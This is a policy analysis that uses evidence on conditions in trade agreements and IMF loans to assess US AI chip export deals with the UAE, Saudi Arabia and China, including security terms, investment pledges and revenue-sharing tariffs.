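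A buyer's alternatives also affect whether conditions work. In a study of EU trade agreements, Jung argues that trade deals without human rights conditions make it easier for governments to ignore the EU's conditions, because those deals offer another source of trade. A second chip supplier that set no security terms would weaken American terms in the same way.

### Forest clauses and farm exports

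Governments are also more likely to add a condition where they expect a problem, which can make a useful clause look harmful. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements* (Abman, Lundberg and Ruta, 2021) studies clauses that require governments to prevent deforestation or protect biodiversity. Across all the agreements in the data, these clauses were associated with about 7 percent more forest loss, because negotiators tended to include them where forests were already at risk.

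To correct for this, Abman and colleagues estimated how likely each agreement was to contain a forest clause, based on features such as the members' forest cover, biodiversity and earlier agreements. They then used satellite estimates of forest loss from 2001 to 2014 to compare 35 agreements that had a clause with 10 similar ones that did not. Yearly forest loss in the member countries rose by about 23 percent after agreements without a clause took effect, but hardly rose after agreements with one.

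They also measured what the clauses did to trade and production. The area of harvested farmland grew by about 5 percent after agreements without a clause took effect, but did not grow after agreements with one. Farm output and exports still increased under agreements with a clause, but by less. The condition therefore achieved its goal but weakened the agreement's main purpose of expanding trade. However, *The State of Agricultural Commodity Markets 2022*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reports that environmental clauses lowered greenhouse gas emissions without limiting countries' capacity to export.

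Abman and colleagues found little evidence that the clauses affected timber production or exports of forest products. The benefit to forests seems to have come from slower expansion of farmland, so clauses could succeed on average while controls on illegal logging remained weak. The result is therefore consistent with the history of the US agreement with Peru, where American officials waited years before asking for an audit of suspicious timber.

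The main limitation is that the comparison group, used to estimate what would have happened without a clause, has only 10 agreements, so a few unusual ones could change the result. In the published version, Abman, Lundberg and Ruta (2024) call their evidence "plausibly causal" rather than "causal," the word used in the earlier paper.

### Labor clauses change laws more than practice

Labor clauses have a weaker record. *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?* (Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2026) studied 105 developing countries from 1995 to 2021, scoring each country's labor laws separately from the rights workers could exercise in practice. The averages were 8.9 for laws and 4.6 for practice. Labor clauses backed by a procedure for settling disputes improved the laws but had no measurable effect on practice, so the gap between the two grew. Clauses without such a procedure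 had no significant effect on either.

Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso dealt with the selection problem by using the labor clauses that a country's trade partners had signed with other countries. A country whose partners often sign such clauses is more likely to sign one itself, whatever its own labor record. This works only if the partners' other agreements do not affect the country's labor rights in any other way. This assumption is debatable because a partner that insists on labor clauses may also press for labor rights through aid or diplomacy.

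Earlier studies found a similar gap. Sari, Raess and Kucera (2016) examined clauses between 1990 and 2012 that provided for cooperation on union rights and for institutions to support it. According to Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso, the study found that these clauses reduced violations in law but not in practice. However, Bazillier and Rana (2025) found that agreements with institutions for cooperation improved both law and practice, while legally enforceable clauses led countries to ratify more labor conventions but did not improve practice. Another study found that Latin American countries hired more labor inspectors and carried out more inspections after signing trade agreements with the United States.

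A chip deal could leave a similar gap between passing a law and enforcing it. A host government can quickly pass an export control law that satisfies its supplier, but finding out who is using a data center takes money and trained staff. A supplier that checks only the law could mistake its passage for compliance.

Fewer studies test whether labor clauses reduce trade, and their results conflict. In data on 103 countries from 1995 to 2012, the economist Isao Kamata found that agreements with labor clauses were associated with higher earnings but lower trade in middle-income countries. When he later counted only the stronger clauses, the association with labor conditions disappeared.

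In *Labor clauses in trade agreements: Hidden protectionism?* (2022), the economists Céline Carrère, Marcelo Olarreaga and Damian Raess found that labor clauses had no effect on trade on average. Exports from low-income countries to rich ones increased when the agreement provided for close cooperation on labor. On balance, these studies do not support the fear that labor conditions usually damage trade. But they measure trade volumes. For a chip deal, the corresponding test would be whether an added goal led to more diversion of chips.

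### Penalties for single factories under the USMCA

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, addresses the gap between law and practice by allowing complaints against individual workplaces. Its rapid response mechanism covers workers' rights to organize and bargain collectively. Once US officials receive a complaint, they have 30 days to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to ask Mexico for a review. If Mexico agrees, it has 45 days to investigate. Meanwhile, the United States can delay the final customs settlement on the workplace's goods, which lets it charge duties later.

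If the governments cannot agree on a remedy, a panel can examine the case. The United States can then withdraw the low tariff on the factory's goods or impose a fine. It can also bar the goods of repeat offenders. Such a case does not affect most of Mexico's exporters, so the penalty does little harm to either country.

The first case, in 2021, concerned a General Motors plant in Silao, where officials had found irregularities in a vote on the workers' contract. The workers rejected the contract in a new vote that August, elected an independent union in February 2022 and won a raise of 8.5 percent in May. By January 2025 the United States had used the mechanism more than 30 times. The U.S. government says the settlements benefited more than 30,000 workers, some of whom received back pay. Few disputes have reached a panel, and the first panel to rule, in 2024, decided that it had no jurisdiction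 over a long-running dispute at the San Martín mine.

These figures come from the government that brought the cases, and they do not show what would have happened without the cases. Mexico had reformed its labor law in 2019 and required workers to vote on existing contracts by May 2023, so some of the old contracts would have ended anyway. The mechanism also depends on someone reporting violations. Workers know when an employer has fired a union organizer, but data center staff may not know who controls a remote customer's account.

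The same approach could still work for chips. A threat to suspend deliveries to a single data center would be easier to carry out, and so more credible, than the BIS threat to downgrade a whole country. But it would give the host government less reason to police its other data centers, unless repeated cases led to a penalty for the whole country.

### How many conditions are too many? Evidence from IMF loans

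Trade studies mostly compare agreements with and without one kind of condition, while IMF loans show what can happen when a lender imposes many at once. The IMF pays out most of its loans in installments and can stop paying if the borrower does not meet the conditions. Some conditions are numerical targets, such as a limit on the budget deficit. Others, called structural conditions, require changes to laws or institutions, such as a new tax code or the sale of a state company.

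A 2007 evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that programs approved between 1995 and 2004 had an average of about 17 structural conditions per program year, roughly a third of them outside the IMF's core areas of expertise. Borrowers met only about half of the conditions on time, though they did better in core areas such as taxation and the management of public spending. Even when borrowers complied, lasting reform often did not follow, partly because many conditions required only a plan or a draft law.

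The IMF had tried since 2000 to use fewer conditions, but the evaluation found that their number had not fallen. One reason was that aid donors and the European Union relied on IMF conditions to monitor their own programs. Government agencies could come to use chip licenses for their own goals in the same way, since a department that wants investment or crop sales has an incentive to attach its request to a license that the buyer badly needs.

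Having many conditions also makes strict enforcement harder. Suppose a borrower has a 90 percent chance of meeting each condition, and success on one does not affect the others. The borrower has a 73 percent chance of meeting all its conditions if there are three, but only a 17 percent chance if there are 17. With 17, the lender has to interrupt most of its programs or excuse most of the failures. If it usually excuses them, borrowers learn that they can miss a condition without losing the loan. A chip supplier can limit this problem by stating in advance which breaches will stop deliveries.

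The evaluators suggested a rough limit of four or five structural conditions a year. The IMF did not adopt a limit, but in 2009 it abolished the category of structural conditions that required a formal waiver if a borrower missed one. Officials now judge progress on structural reforms as part of a broader review. That year the IMF also created the Flexible Credit Line for countries with very strong economic records. These countries must qualify before borrowing and then face no further policy conditions.

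The sociologists Alexander Kentikelenis and Thomas Stubbs and the political economist Lawrence King counted more than 55,000 conditions in IMF loans to 131 countries between 1985 and 2014, and found that the number of structural conditions rose again after 2008.

Researchers disagree about whether having more conditions causes programs to fail. In an IMF study of 170 programs approved between 1992 and 1998, Anna Ivanova and colleagues found that success depended mainly on politics in the borrowing country, such as the strength of special interests, and not on the number of conditions. More recently, Bernhard Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis found that programs with more conditions were interrupted more often. The selection problem arises here too, because the IMF may impose more conditions on governments it already distrusts.

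There is clearer evidence that a lender's other interests weaken its penalties. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), the political scientist Randall Stone found that the IMF suspended loans for shorter periods when the borrower had influence with a major donor country. Exchanging chips for investment raises a similar concern, because a buyer's value to the supplier could shield the buyer from penalties after a breach.

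### Design features that went with success

None of these studies varied one feature of an agreement at a time, so they cannot show exactly which features caused the successes. They do suggest which ones a chip supplier should consider first.

Specific duties seem to help when they require something close to the intended result. The USMCA mechanism can require a new vote at a named factory, and anyone can check whether it took place. Many IMF conditions were just as specific, but a government could meet them by submitting a draft law on time, without changing anything. For chips, a duty to account for every server is therefore more useful than a duty to adopt a compliance plan.

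An outside inspector mattered most in Cambodia, where the government's inspectors had little credibility. The ILO also encouraged managers to cooperate by giving factories time to correct problems before it named the factories publicly. A chip inspector could likewise allow time to correct poor record-keeping, but should report missing chips at once, because a delay would give the operator time to hide them.

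Graduated penalties are easier to use than the threat to end a whole agreement. Cambodia could lose part of a bonus, and a Mexican factory can lose its low tariff while other trade continues. But small penalties may not deter a buyer that gains a lot from diversion, so penalties need to escalate to full suspension. The evidence on formal enforcement is mixed. Abman and colleagues found that special procedures for environmental disputes worked no better than an agreement's general procedures, and Bazillier and Rana found better results from cooperation than from legal enforceability.

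Kim's study and the Cambodian bonuses both support asking for reform before granting the benefit. A one-time reward gives the buyer no reason to keep complying after receiving it, which is why Polaski emphasizes that Cambodia had to earn its bonus again every year. A chip supplier could require inspections to be working before the first delivery, start with a modest quota and raise it only after each clean audit. If the supplier also wanted investment, it could negotiate a separate reward, such as lower tariffs, so that a new factory would not earn the buyer more chips.

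## Chips for investment and alliance: the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In its chip deals with Gulf governments, the United States started with small quotas and attached security conditions, much as the Cambodian case suggests it should. But it also withheld licenses as leverage for investment, and in July 2026 it stopped requiring licenses for a list of approved buyers in the UAE. Official documents are incomplete, and many details, including the number of chips promised, come from unnamed officials quoted in the press.

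The main Gulf buyers are two state-backed AI companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

### G42 before the deals

The United States has restricted advanced chip exports to both countries since 2023 because it feared the chips would reach China. It was particularly concerned about G42. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report about a 2022 US intelligence assessment. According to the assessment, G42 had provided the Chinese company Huawei with technology that later helped improve Chinese missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory." The Biden administration considered putting G42 on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need special permission to receive American goods.

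In November 2023, G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, after G42 had removed Huawei equipment from its operations. Microsoft gained a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used its technology. The Biden administration later approved some chip exports to the UAE.

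G42 had therefore made security concessions in the hope of getting American technology before the UAE pledged to invest in the United States. In that earlier bargain, G42 received investment and did not have to provide any.

### The May 2025 framework

In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The two governments signed an AI agreement when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi that May. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned campus with 5 gigawatts of data centers, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. Under the department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the campus would meet US security standards, and the two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest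 in the United States.

The condition on matching investment appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The best-known figure, 500,000 chips a year, is not in any of these documents. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report, attributes it to unnamed sources. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, a Bloomberg report from October 2025, adds G42's share and a different version of the matching condition.

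| Subject | Published terms | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | None stated | Up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42 |
| Matching investment | US data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE | A dollar of US investment for each dollar of chips |
| Security | Measures against diversion, customer checks, and UAE regulations closer to American ones | Some US officials found the security conditions too vague |

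The two versions of the matching condition could require very different sums. Chips are only part of the cost of a data center, so matching a whole site would normally cost more than matching its chips. But the White House wording allows the UAE to "invest in, build, or finance" the American sites. If a loan or a minority stake counts as matching an entire site, the UAE could meet the condition with much less money.

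Bloomberg's sources also said that Washington had earlier planned to approve only about 100,000 chips a year. Some officials thought the United States had received too little in return for raising the number to 500,000, especially on China. If they were right, the quota grew faster than the safeguards. However, these internal critics spoke anonymously, and nobody has published the drafts that would confirm their account.

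David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the deal as a way to keep Huawei out of the Middle East. He also said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips. Huawei had offered Emirati customers a few thousand older chips and remote access to better ones in China. Sacks saw this as a reason to approve exports quickly. Other officials took the small offer as a sign that Huawei could not supply much, which would have given Washington time to bargain.

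### Licenses in return for investment plans

The first licenses took almost five months. The Star reports that in October 2025 BIS approved several billion dollars of Nvidia exports after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest an equal amount in the United States. A US official described this sequence but would not give the amounts. Further licenses would depend partly on how the investment plans developed.

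The United States issued licenses in return for planned investment, and the report does not say that the money had arrived. Issuing the licenses in stages protected the United States if the plans fell through. But it could also have made Washington slower to punish a security breach while investment was still due.

Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that the October licenses went only to American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle, and not to G42. G42 said its safeguards already met or exceeded license conditions. It used only Western hardware, encrypted its computing systems, and kept them physically separate from equipment such as cameras and cooling so that an attacker could not enter through a weaker device. G42 screened customers, barred Chinese nationals from working at the data centers, and watched for changes in computing activity that might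 mean a customer was training a dangerously powerful model.

The UAE's investment plans covered the whole country, so they do not explain why American companies received licenses before G42. Doubts about G42's past ties to China are a more likely reason. This sequence also benefited American cloud companies by giving them a head start over a local rival.

In its November 19 *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The announcement coincided with Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to the United States, according to Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025).

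These quotas were small compared with the plans. A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. G42's reported share of the May deal was 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years.

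The equal quotas also suggest that the size of a country's investment pledge did not determine how many chips it received. The UAE had pledged $1.4 trillion and Saudi Arabia $600 billion, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). If quotas had been proportional to pledges, the UAE would have received more than twice as many chips as Saudi Arabia. Washington may have wanted to test both buyers with a small shipment, or to avoid favoring one Gulf ally over the other.

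The Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. The Middle East Institute memo, which supports the deals, urges the department to publish the requirements so that other companies know what they have to meet. Outsiders could then also compare the terms with those of earlier licenses and judge whether the department eased its conditions in return for the investment pledges.

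G42 offered further safeguards three months later. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that G42 had agreed to cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. It would also build a shared monitoring system to let American officials see whether anyone was misusing its UAE clusters. Helberg described this as a voluntary pilot that other large companies might copy. At the time, G42 had approval for far fewer chips than it wanted, so the offer is consistent with the idea that limited access encourages a buyer to improve its security.

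### The July 2026 rule

The UAE supported the United States in its war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026. TNW cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the fighting started. On July 10, BIS raised the UAE's export status and ended the license requirement for named recipients. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cited as reasons the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

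In the Federal Register, BIS also cited trade and foreign direct investment "valued at over $1 trillion." The White House had put Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, so the BIS figure is almost 30 times larger. BIS may have included pledges or holdings of shares and bonds, but it did not explain the number.

The list of approved recipients, which can receive advanced chips without a license, includes UAE government agencies and the armed forces. It also includes eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries, as well as G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42. BIS set no limit on the number of chips that any of them can receive.

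Other Emirati companies, including state-owned corporations and government contractors, still need a license. BIS said it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi. The regulatory text does not include this promise, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), so exports involving MGX still go through individual review.

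A company not on the list can ask to join it. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS did not include the Defense Department, which normally helps review export license applications. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* calls the details of the process thin.

BIS wrote no investment condition into the rule. BIS said in its press release that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment, but no company on the list loses its approval if the investment falls short. Under the earlier system, BIS could withhold the next license if it was dissatisfied with either investment or security. It can no longer do so for the companies on the list.

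The change could also relax a second security control. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, and investors must notify it of some deals involving sensitive technology. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE government to face fewer mandatory filings because of its new export status. The UAE, which had long sought faster approval of its investments, therefore gained easier access to chips and possibly to American companies.

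Only G42's and Core42's approvals have an end date. The two companies must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again. The regulatory text simply ends their approvals on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS did not define "U.S. companies," so law firms have had to guess. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes the term to mean companies headquartered in the United States.

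The definition matters for security. In September 2026, according to TNW's summary of a Bloomberg report, G42 executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was setting up a new company in the United States. A majority owner such as a large American cloud company could replace managers, open the records to auditors and answer to American courts for what it found. A new American holding company with the same owners and managers might change little in the data centers.

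### Did the security conditions lapse?

*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) makes the main case against the rule, arguing that G42 can now buy huge numbers of chips without the security conditions that came with earlier licenses. Those conditions had limited China's remote access to data centers in the UAE. Under the rule, it warns, the US government would also find it harder to protect AI models there from theft. The article finds no new security commitments from the UAE in return, and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

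Several law firms describe a narrower change. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) says press reports often overstated the change, because BIS must approve recipients by name. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, stress that the final recipient and every end user must be on the list. An approved company that buys chips for an unapproved one still needs a license. The separate controls on forbidden end uses and end users also remain.

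| Term | G42 under the November 2025 approval | G42 under the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips | No stated limit |
| Security and reporting conditions | Required but unpublished | None stated |
| Controls on forbidden end uses and end users | Apply | Apply |
| End of permission | Unpublished | April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts |

The law firms are right that most Emirati companies gained no new access to chips. But Just Security's complaint concerns what the listed companies must do after they receive chips, and the continuing controls do not fully address it. A license can require G42 to report on its customers every month and admit inspectors. End-use controls mainly forbid an exporter to ship when it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that someone will misuse the goods, and they do not by themselves require G42 to report anything.

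The approval of every end user also covers less than it seems to, because US export regulations define an end user as someone abroad who receives and ultimately uses the exported item. A Chinese company that rents computing time from G42 receives no chips, so it may never need a place on the list. Just Security was therefore right that remote access was a weakness. The BIS remote access rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, also applies to Gulf data centers and has since narrowed this gap.

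Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputes the criticism, saying that the new status would strengthen AI security and that some of the commentary was inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 and Core42 do have a reason to maintain their safeguards at least until April 2027, because BIS could otherwise let their approval expire. Morgan Lewis expects the systems that Emirati companies built for earlier licenses to shape what Washington demands from others.

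BIS did not make the approval depend on the monitoring G42 offered in February, though that offer could count as something the United States received in return for the July rule. If G42 stopped sharing data with American officials, it would risk its renewal but would not break any published condition of its current approval.

### The pledges and the president's family

Both governments say the UAE is keeping its investment promise. The UAE Embassy reports that an Emirati official and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reviewed a progress report that put the UAE significantly ahead of its first-year targets. The UAE's trade minister said in July 2026 that the investments were ahead of schedule. These claims come from the parties to the deal, and as of October 2025 the UAE had not broken down the $1.4 trillion into specific projects.

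The total averages $140 billion a year, four times the entire $35 billion of Emirati direct investment that the White House reported for 2023. The UAE could come closer to the total by counting other kinds of spending. In the same document, the White House described Etihad Airways' order for 28 Boeing aircraft as a commitment to "invest" $14.5 billion.

Buying an existing company does not necessarily add American computing power either. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* lists MGX's part in the purchase of Aligned Data Centers, which valued the company at about $40 billion. Most of the price of such a purchase normally goes to the previous owners, and computing power increases only if the new owners build more than the old ones would have. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, but it might well have done so for the expected profits alone.

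A private financial relationship complicates the case. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Just Security puts the price at half a billion dollars, and TNW reports that the sale took place shortly before Trump returned to office. MGX later invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a value of one dollar.

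Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the July rule corrupt and asked Lutnick and the head of BIS to testify. A timeline from the committee's Democratic staff lists Emirati deals alongside favorable decisions by the administration. For example, the Treasury announced a faster review process for some foreign investors less than a week after the Binance deal.

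When asked about the World Liberty purchase in February, Helberg said the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway, so the UAE got nothing it would otherwise have been refused. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, found no evidence in the rule that the financial dealings had influenced it. TNW reports that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

The timeline cannot show whether World Liberty influenced the chip deal, because the UAE would have wanted chips and the administration would have wanted investment without it. The relationship still matters for enforcement, because a president whose family earns money from a buyer's chairman has a private reason to avoid a dispute with that buyer, whether or not this affects any decision. The relationship also makes threats of suspension less credible to other governments.

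### What the added goals did

Investment seems to have slowed access to chips, and alliance seems to have sped it up. The October licenses waited at least partly for investment plans. The July upgrade came less than five months after the war began, and BIS explicitly rewarded the UAE's help in the war. But investment was probably not the only cause of the earlier delay. Some officials had doubts about security, and a risk analyst told Semafor that the administration might have lacked the staff time to process licenses.

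The delay itself probably did little harm to security. Until large shipments arrived, the UAE had few advanced American chips to divert, so the security terms had little to protect. The greater danger was that the UAE would turn to China, but Huawei could offer little. G42 sought other suppliers, but AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm are also American.

Waiting gave the United States leverage, some of which it used to get investment. Semafor reported that G42's safeguards already met industry standards in October, which left G42 with few improvements to offer. If that was true, Washington lost little security by also asking for money. But four months later, G42 agreed to a major improvement, letting American officials monitor its clusters. If Washington had asked only for security, it might have obtained monitoring sooner and made it binding. It might also have failed, since the UAE could have been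 less willing to accept monitoring without the larger partnership.

The July rule gives the clearest evidence of dilution. BIS removed the quantity limit and the license conditions for G42, citing a mix of military help, investment and export controls. Investment may not have caused the change, however, because the administration generally favored selling American AI technology abroad and might have relaxed the terms for a friendly government that had pledged nothing.

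The rule also made it harder to cut off a buyer. Under a license with a fixed quantity, shipments stop when the quota runs out, and BIS only has to refuse the next application. But an American company on the new list keeps its approval until BIS removes it. G42's approval ends in April 2027 unless BIS acts. If G42 becomes American-owned by then, its new shareholders would join the UAE government in opposing any later suspension. No public record shows BIS confirming a serious breach by G42 or Humain since the 2025 deals, so BIS's willingness to suspend them is untested.

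Outsiders also cannot tell whether the recipients comply. Neither government has published counts of installed chips or audits of remote customers. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42 had severed its ties with China. The BIS officer stationed in the UAE and the monitoring system may have produced better evidence, but none of it is public.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE both made large investment pledges and received the same quota in November 2025, but only the UAE got the July upgrade. Any of several differences might explain this, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of investment. The UAE had pledged more money, helped in the war and, in BIS's view, become a regional leader in export controls. G42 had also agreed to American monitoring, and its chairman had financial ties to the president's family.

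Later decisions could help to separate the investment and security motives. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek similar treatment, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as the template. If Saudi Arabia sped up its investments and got the same terms without adopting comparable monitoring, money would look more important than security. G42's renewal will also be informative, because BIS could either require proof that the monitoring works before it extends the approval or accept a change of ownership as sufficient.

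## Chips for revenue and trade peace: sales to China

In the Gulf deals, American officials worried that a partner might let chips reach China. When the United States sells to China directly, its security terms have to limit what a rival's companies do with chips they openly own. Since August 2025 the Trump administration has also claimed a share of the revenue from these sales and bargained over chip controls alongside tariffs and minerals.

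### From a halt to a 15 percent share

The first deal concerned Nvidia's H20, which the company designed to stay within the export limits of 2022 and 2023. In *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, William Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls such designs predictable. In 1983, for example, the United States put tariffs on Japanese motorcycles with engines above 700cc, and within a few months manufacturers were marketing 695cc models.

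In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), Nvidia said officials had cited the risk that the H20 would end up in a Chinese supercomputer and had told the company that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future." Four months later the administration agreed to license both chips, and the two companies agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales. International Business Times' *Nvidia, AMD To Hand Over 15% Of China AI Chip Revenue* cites a Bernstein estimate that the payment could cut gross margins on the chips by 5 to 15 percentage points.

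The chips had not changed since April, so officials had either revised their view of the risk or accepted it in return for something. Reinsch reports that critics saw hints of two motives, the payments and President Trump's wish for a one-on-one meeting with President Xi Jinping. Since both were present, the decision does not show how much either mattered.

### A 25 percent share, collected as a tariff

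On December 8, 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and about nine times the maximum that US controls allowed. Supporters of the August deal had argued that the H20 was safe to sell because it was below the existing limit, but that argument did not apply to the H200.

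The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, notes that Trump denied China the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, in trade negotiations. IFP also describes the H200 as a previous-generation chip that still powers some of America's largest data centers.

The administration collects its 25 percent when the chips pass through the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but the January 2026 export rule requires a US laboratory to test them before they go to China, so Nvidia has to import them first. Trump's January 14 proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips entering the country. US customs law often refunds duties on goods that importers re-export, but the proclamation rules out this refund, called drawback, so the government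 keeps the money after the chips leave for China.

The duty exempts chips for US data centers, repairs, research, startups and several other domestic uses. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that it also applies only to chips within two narrow performance ranges. One range, with a TPP from 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth from 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, covers the H200. The other covers AMD's MI325X. A company also pays the duty if it imports such chips into the United States before selling them to foreign customers outside China, so the duty can raise the cost of sales to allies.

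A 25 percent import duty may bring in less than 25 percent of sales revenue, because customs officials charge it on the declared import value. If a chip enters at a value of $24,000 and sells in China for $30,000, the duty is $6,000, or 20 percent of the sale.

### Can the government charge for a license?

Two legal rules seem to forbid what the administration did. The Constitution's Export Clause says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act bans fees "in connection with" an application for an export license. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds it unsettled whether either rule forbids the administration's actions.

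The Supreme Court has read the Export Clause broadly. It struck down taxes on the bills of lading that accompany exported goods and on marine insurance for export shipments. But it let the government tax the whole income of a company that mostly exported, because every company paid that tax. The government may also charge exporters for a service if the charge roughly matches their use of it, which a fee set as a percentage of a chip's value is unlikely to do.

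Reinsch points out that many of the chips in the August deal go to China from Taiwan, so no American state exports them, which gave the administration a possible defense. The January arrangement weakens that defense because the chips enter the United States first. Officials can now call the charge an import tariff, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a court might still see it as a tax on goods already on their way abroad, since the chips would not enter the country without the testing requirement.

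Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) reports that several former officials had doubts about the August payment. One of them, Kendler, now a lawyer at Mayer Brown, called the legal authority "murky, even if these are side deals outside the licensing process." Jeannette Chu, a former senior policy adviser at BIS, asked whether the payment was part of the licensing process that began with the government's letters to the companies in April. If it was, the ban on license fees would apply more clearly.

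ArentFox Schiff suggests that the tariff may be a way around that ban, because the money comes from a customs duty under a different law. Opponents can reply that the duty and the export rule took effect on the same day and cover the same chips. Defenders can answer that chips made in the United States would avoid the duty even if they went to China. No court appears to have interpreted the ban.

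The duty also needs its own legal basis. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Commerce Department had found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. But taxing chips passing through on their way to China does little to reduce that dependence. Trump had also announced the 25 percent share two weeks before the department sent him its report. The best argument for the duty is that companies could avoid it by making the chips in America, which would strengthen domestic production.

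These questions may never reach a judge, because the companies that pay have little reason to sue. If they won, the government could refuse their licenses. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, but only for access to its records.

The ban on fees keeps revenue out of licensing decisions, much as an independent agency would, because officials raise no money by approving a sale. That protection disappears if the government can collect the same money through a tariff on the same chips.

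### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires nine certifications from an exporter before officials will review H200-class sales case by case. The table sorts them by the harm they mainly prevent.

| Certification | What the exporter must confirm or supply | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Product data | The chip's specifications, any changes to them, and the number shipped to US customers | Both: specifications support testing, and the count supports the volume limit |
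| US supply | Exports will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips for US users | Industrial policy |
| Volume | Computing power sent to China and Macau is at most half of what US customers have received in the same product | Industrial policy, with some effect on security |
| End use | No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no access for barred parties | Security |
| Customer screening | The buyer's procedures for checking who uses the chips | Security |
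| Remote users | A list of intended remote users with ties to eight places of concern | Security |
| Cloud services | Cloud operators will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission | Security |
| Physical security | How the buyer protects the site | Security |
| US testing | An independent US laboratory will check every shipment | Security, though it also makes the tariff possible |

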